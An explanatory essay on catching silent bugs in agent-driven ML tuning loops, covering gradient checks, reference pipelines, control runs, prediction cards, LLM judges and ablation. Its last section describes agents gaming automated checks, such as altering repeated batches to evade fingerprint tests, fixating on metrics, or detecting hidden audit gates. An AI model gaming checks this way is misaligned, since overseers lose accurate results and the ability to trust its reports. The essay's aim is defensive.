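Libraries usually compute gradients automatically, but developers and agents sometimes write the gradient code by hand to make it faster. A numerical gradient check tests such code by moving an input x slightly up and down and measuring the slope:

(f(x + ε) − f(x − ε)) / 2ε

For f(x) = x³ at x = 2, the central difference with ε = 0.01 gives 12.0001. The exact gradient is 12, so a routine that returned 8 would clearly be wrong.

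*Seven Bugs in Seven Backward Passes*, by the blogger henry-the-frog, describes an afternoon of such checks on a home-made neural-network library. The library passed more than 1,200 tests and the loss fell during training, but the checks found seven bugs, five of them in gradient code. A simplified formula for one normalization layer was wrong by 50 to 80 percent. The network still trained, but more slowly and to a worse result, and without a correct version for comparison, the slow training didn't look like a bug.

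A numerical gradient check compares the gradient with the function as coded, so it won't catch a wrong loss whose gradient is computed correctly. It also needs two evaluations of the function for every input value, so people run it on small layers rather than whole models.

*torchtest2* combines an optional gradient check with 17 other tests on a single batch, which together take about a second. One test replaces an example in the batch and checks that the outputs for the others stay the same. It exposed a real bug in GCViT, an image model from a popular library, whose predictions depended on the other images in the batch. *torchtest2* caught 78 percent of planted bugs in 191 models from families that the developer had not used while building the tool. However, most real silent bugs are in code that such a tool never runs.

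Comparing the pipeline with a slow reference version checks more of it. *TTrace* gives the same starting weights and data to a program that uses many processors and to a simpler one that uses a single processor. It runs one training step in each and compares the intermediate results layer by layer. Some differences are harmless, because computers round numbers and the two programs add them in different orders. To find out how large these differences should be, the tool runs the reference a second time with random changes to its inputs, about the size of a rounding error. A discrepancy well above that level points to a bug.

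In one such bug, splitting the model between processors made the program look up the wrong vectors for some words. The loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ from the correct run's by 3 percent. TTrace can detect the bug after one step. To locate the bug, it can feed each layer the same inputs in both programs, so that an error in one layer doesn't spread to the next.

For a tuning loop, this suggests treating edits differently according to their purpose. If an agent says that an edit only makes the code faster or tidier, the results should match the incumbent's up to rounding. If an edit changes the training method, the incumbent can't show what the new results should be, but everything the edit was not meant to change should still match.

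### Measuring luck

Repeated seeds and higher thresholds protect against a different mistake, accepting an edit that does nothing. Li and colleagues describe a loop at Meta whose threshold, 0.0005 on an error measure, was based on unchanged control runs. These controls made up 155 of the 1,252 completed runs, about one in eight.

Many edits could still pass by luck. Each round compared about seven candidates with one control. If none of the seven has an effect and the noise is roughly normal, the chance that at least one clears the threshold is about 57 percent. Two extra runs, one of the best candidate and one of the control, would reduce that chance to about 12 percent.

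The campaign's totals also suggest that luck played a part. The loop accepted 325 candidates, but the final model improved the error measure by 0.0224, about 45 times the threshold of 0.0005. The accepted candidates can't all have been separate, lasting gains of at least that threshold, though the loop didn't build on every one. In one case, the agent removed an accepted change after 18 further experiments showed it was harmful.

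A threshold also has to account for variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that scores varied between runs with different seeds about twice as much as the limited number of test questions would predict. A loop that bases its threshold on test-set size alone would therefore set it too low. A held-out metric needs a threshold as well. In one run described in *Regimes* (2026), a loop with a loose held-out test accepted five changes in a row. The gain in accuracy reached 0.09 after the third change and fell to 0.01 after the fifth.

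The most direct way to test an acceptance procedure is to give it a change that does nothing. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, did this for a statistic used to judge whether training has taught a language model something new. The statistic is the share of problems the model failed on all 128 attempts before training that it solves at least once afterward. The researchers evaluated the same model twice, with no training in between. It failed 25 competition problems on every attempt the first time and solved seven of them the second time, so the statistic was 0.280.

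Requiring two successes instead of one lowered the rate to zero on that pair of evaluations, because the model had solved each of the seven problems only once in 128 attempts. This seemed to fix the statistic, but the zero was due to luck, since the stricter rule gave an average rate of 0.058 across all 110 ordered pairs of the researchers' 11 evaluations of the untrained model. Estimates from only four evaluations still ranged from 0.022 to 0.098, and it took nine to get reliably within 0.02 of the full result. The researchers didn't need to run any extra evaluations, because each part of the study had already tested the untrained model as its starting point.

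A tuning loop could use the same control by submitting edits that change only a comment and counting how many it accepts. If the true acceptance rate were 21 percent, 25 such edits would estimate it with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. This would reveal a badly set threshold or a stale score for the incumbent, but it would not check the content of the real edits. Running more seeds doesn't help against a leak either, because the gain from a leak repeats across seeds.

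### Writing down a prediction first

A loop can also require the agent to commit to a prediction. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that train a simulated four-legged robot to walk between obstacles. Before each experiment, an agent fills in a card with the result it expects and the outcome that would prove it wrong. Nobody can change these entries once the experiment starts. The agents completed 27 experiments in each of two versions of the system, and recorded 20 of their hypotheses as falsified in one version and 19 in the other. In one experiment the score rose by 2.6 points, but the agent recorded a failure because its card had required a rise of 3.

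One group of agents found a serious gap in the training data by following up failed predictions. They were training a robot to imitate an expert program. One agent added a loss term, predicting that it would make the robot's behavior more consistent. It did, but only because the robot now steered half as strongly in response to obstacles. After a second failed experiment, the agents examined the expert and found that its sideways speed was exactly zero in all 8.65 million frames of the demonstrations, so the robot had no examples of sidestepping to imitate. With new demonstrations that included sidestepping and braking, the robot's score rose by about 12 points from the starting version, to roughly 91.

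An accept-if-better rule would have discarded the first two experiments, and probably the clue they provided. But the study doesn't measure how much the cards helped, because both versions used them. Agents on about seven different approaches had also reached the same diagnosis of the expert before one acted on it.

Predictions are most useful for catching edits that never take effect, such as a change to a setting that the program ignores. They are less useful for catching a small defect in a successful edit. In one version of the robot study, the component that proposed ideas was often wrong about the size of an effect even when its designs worked. When forecasts are that rough, a result half a standard deviation below the prediction is no reason for suspicion.

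### Whether a good explanation is evidence

Agents can also explain why an edit should work, and another model can judge the explanation before the training run. *Rehearse* tested this on 296 pairs of proposed edits from earlier agent runs. In each pair, one edit had improved the score and the other had not. The judge read what each edit would change, how, and why it should help. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and its verdict counted only if the two answers agreed. Those verdicts were right 79.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

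Removing the reasons and the implementation plans hurt the judge's performance more than any other change to the prompt, so the explanations evidently contained useful information. Their fluency can't have been what helped, because a language model that didn't know the results wrote the reasons for both good and bad edits.

The judge's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. In a larger set of 366 pairs, it was right 82.8 percent of the time at the start of a run but only 56.9 percent after the loop had accepted three or more changes, even though the share of pairs on which it gave a verdict rose from 76 to 85 percent. Giving the judge a short list of similar past edits and their outcomes brought its accuracy back up to 83.5 percent.

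An agent's explanation is weak evidence that an edit is correct if the agent could easily have written one for a faulty edit. Suppose 80 percent of edits are correct, and an agent writes a convincing explanation for 95 percent of the correct ones and 90 percent of the faulty ones. A convincing explanation then raises the probability that an edit is correct only from 80 to 81 percent. Suppose instead that the explanation leads to a specific prediction, which comes true for 80 percent of correct edits and 20 percent of faulty ones. If the prediction comes true, the probability rises to 94 percent. Even then, the explanation may be wrong, as with the robot that became more consistent by reacting less.

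Rehearse is also unsuited to finding bugs. Its judge predicts whether an edit will raise the score, so an accurate judge should favor an edit whose leak raises it. The judge also reads the plan before the agent writes the code, so it can't catch coding mistakes. A reviewer that reads the finished script can catch them, and one at Amazon corrected 14 bugs in its first use.

### Removing parts and rebuilding them

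Periodic ablation is the kind of pruning that the speedrun agents rarely did. *EvoCast* (2026), a system in which agents design forecasting models, classifies each component by how the score changes when that component is removed. The component is essential if the score clearly falls, harmful or redundant if it clearly rises, and weak or uncertain if it changes little.

Components that should matter but make no difference deserve the most attention from anyone looking for masked bugs, because a coding mistake may have disconnected them. Reading the code is better than deleting such a component, which could discard a good idea that was never properly tested.

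Pruning takes a moderate amount of time. In a loop like Karpathy's, testing 20 components with three seeds each takes five hours, so a weekly round would take less than one night. The pruning round that saved 20 steps in Prime Intellect's speedrun suggests that this time can be worth spending. But ablation can't remove a bug that is part of a useful component, because removing the component also removes its benefit.

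A clean reference version could catch such a bug. A team would keep a second, simple pipeline and have another agent add each accepted change to it from a written description, without seeing the original code. The two pipelines should agree on the same batch up to rounding. If the team wrote the simple pipeline from scratch, the comparison would also expose old bugs in the starting code, which no comparison with the incumbent can do. But everything would have to be implemented twice, and two agents that use the same model could easily make the same mistake. Vague descriptions would also make the pipelines disagree when neither has a bug.

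The table shows what each check can do against three kinds of problem.

| Check | Wrong calculation within seed noise | Leak that raises the score | Edit that never takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invariants | Often | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Numerical gradient check | Wrong gradients only | No | No |
| Comparison with a reference | Yes, where a reference exists | Only if the reference has no leak | Yes, if the reference includes the change |
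| More seeds, higher threshold | No | No | Usually rejects it |
| No-change control | No | No | Measures how often it would pass |
| Written prediction | Only if it affects a predicted quantity | If the gain is implausibly large | Often |
| Ablation | Rarely | Sometimes, if someone questions a huge effect | Yes |

None of them reliably catches a local gain.

### A faster loader that repeats some examples

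Suppose the agent in the earlier loader example saves the same 20 milliseconds per step in another way. Its new loader fetches batches from the disk in advance and keeps them in a small buffer, and the agent again writes in the commit message that the loader provides the same data, only faster. But the code doesn't remove a batch from the buffer after using it, so when the disk falls behind, the loader returns a batch that the model has already seen. On the tuning machine, this happens for 2 percent of batches.

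As before, a five-minute run completes 1,304 steps instead of 1,200, and a correct version of the edit would gain 2.1 times the seed noise. If the model learns nothing from the repeated batches, the bug reduces that gain by half the seed noise, to 1.6 times. A rule that uses one fresh run per version still accepts the buggy edit 87 percent of the time.

The harm could be larger on a cluster with slow shared storage, where perhaps 10 percent of batches would be repeats. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with the same share of repeated text. At the most damaging number of repeats, the loss was 1.0 to 4.2 percent higher than without repetition, and their largest model did only as well as one trained on clean data with 67 percent of the computing power. That model did worst when a small pool of text was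 repeated about 155 times. A large pool repeated a few times did less damage.

Other studies agree that a few repeats do little harm. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found no significant difference in loss after a few passes over the data. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) estimates that, with ordinary amounts of data, repeated text falls to half the value of new text after about four or five passes. It also found that repeats do less harm when they are spread out, but a small buffer would not spread them out. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the effect also depends on the type of text. Repeated mathematics was nearly as good as new mathematics, while heavy repetition of encyclopedia text clearly raised the loss.

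More precise scoring makes the loop more likely to accept the loader. With five runs per version, the loader passes more than 99 percent of the time because the gain in speed is real. A threshold like Meta's would reject it more often, but would also reject many correct versions. The no-change control is irrelevant here. A hidden evaluation like AIRA2's doesn't help either, because the five-minute model really is better.

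The gradients are correct, so a gradient check passes. The single-batch tests in torchtest2 can't detect repetition between batches. A judge like the one in Rehearse would probably recommend the change, since the plan for faster loading is sensible. Ablation would show that the loader is valuable. The run would also take the 1,304 steps the agent predicted, and the gain would be close enough to its forecast. The results would contradict the card only if it had also predicted the number of distinct batches, which would be 1,278 instead of the expected 1,304.

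TrainCheck might stop the edit. It caught a similar real bug, in which several loader processes had the same random seed and fetched identical data. One of its templates can require a function to receive different arguments in each call. TrainCheck compares tensors by short fingerprints, which would match if a batch were repeated. But it would first have to learn the rule from correct runs in which no batch appears twice. If 2 percent of batches were repeats at random, the chance of at least one repeat in the first 100 steps would be 87 percent.

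The best check for this edit is to compare the new loader with the old one. According to the commit message, both load the same data, so a short script can compare their batches without training anything. If the order is fixed, the two sequences should be identical. Checking 200 batches would find a repeat about 98 percent of the time and would take the old loader about four seconds at 20 milliseconds per batch. A person or a reviewing agent could also find the bug by reading the code, but less reliably.

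This check works because someone knows what the edit should leave unchanged. If the commit message had listed only a lower loss as the expected result, the script would have nothing to compare.

### When a check becomes another target

One objection is that an agent will learn to satisfy any automated check, just as it learns to raise the score. If the rule rejects edits that repeat a batch, an agent could add one meaningless token to each repeat so that its fingerprint changes. This can happen without bad intent, because the agent may try several versions of a score-raising edit until one passes, and that version may have a defect the check can't detect.

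*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the signals that guide a search from the test that certifies its results. It compares research agents with fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by feeding software unusual inputs. A fuzzer chooses what to try next based on how much of the code each input reaches, but a separate test decides whether it has found a bug. Similarly, a research agent could use any score to guide its search, while a protected validator would give only a general verdict and never reveal a score or its criteria.

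Some evidence supports hiding checks from the agent. In *Beneath the Diff*, a random search that didn't learn from its results kept 74 to 81 percent of its gains on related tests, far more than the agent did on the same tasks. The loss of transfer therefore came mostly from adapting to the score, and an agent has less to adapt to when a check stays hidden. The study's audit gate, which hid its scores from the agent, also helped. But the agent still found out when the gate had restored an older version, and even a verdict without a score reveals some information, which could add up over hundreds of edits.

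Checks also differ in how easily an agent can pass them without doing what they are meant to ensure. An agent always has a reason to push a score higher, because nearly any score can be raised a little. When the check compares batches, the agent gains nothing beyond a match, and the simplest way to pass is to load the right data. The agent could still write code that behaves correctly only during the test, but this is harder if the script picks its random inputs after the agent submits the edit. A judge that reads explanations is much easier to satisfy, because a better-written explanation may be enough.

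Adding more metrics is less effective on its own. At Amazon, Chandran and colleagues gave their agent extra measures and explained why each mattered, and people reviewed its work between runs. These steps reduced the agent's metric fixation but didn't eliminate it.

People can also read a random sample of accepted edits, which an agent can't prepare for because it doesn't know which ones they will choose. If 5 percent of accepted edits contain a defect that a careful reader would recognize, a sample of 20 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them. After finding one, the team can write an exact test for that kind of defect and run it on every earlier edit. The agent may eventually find a way around the new test too, but by then the test will have checked the earlier edits.
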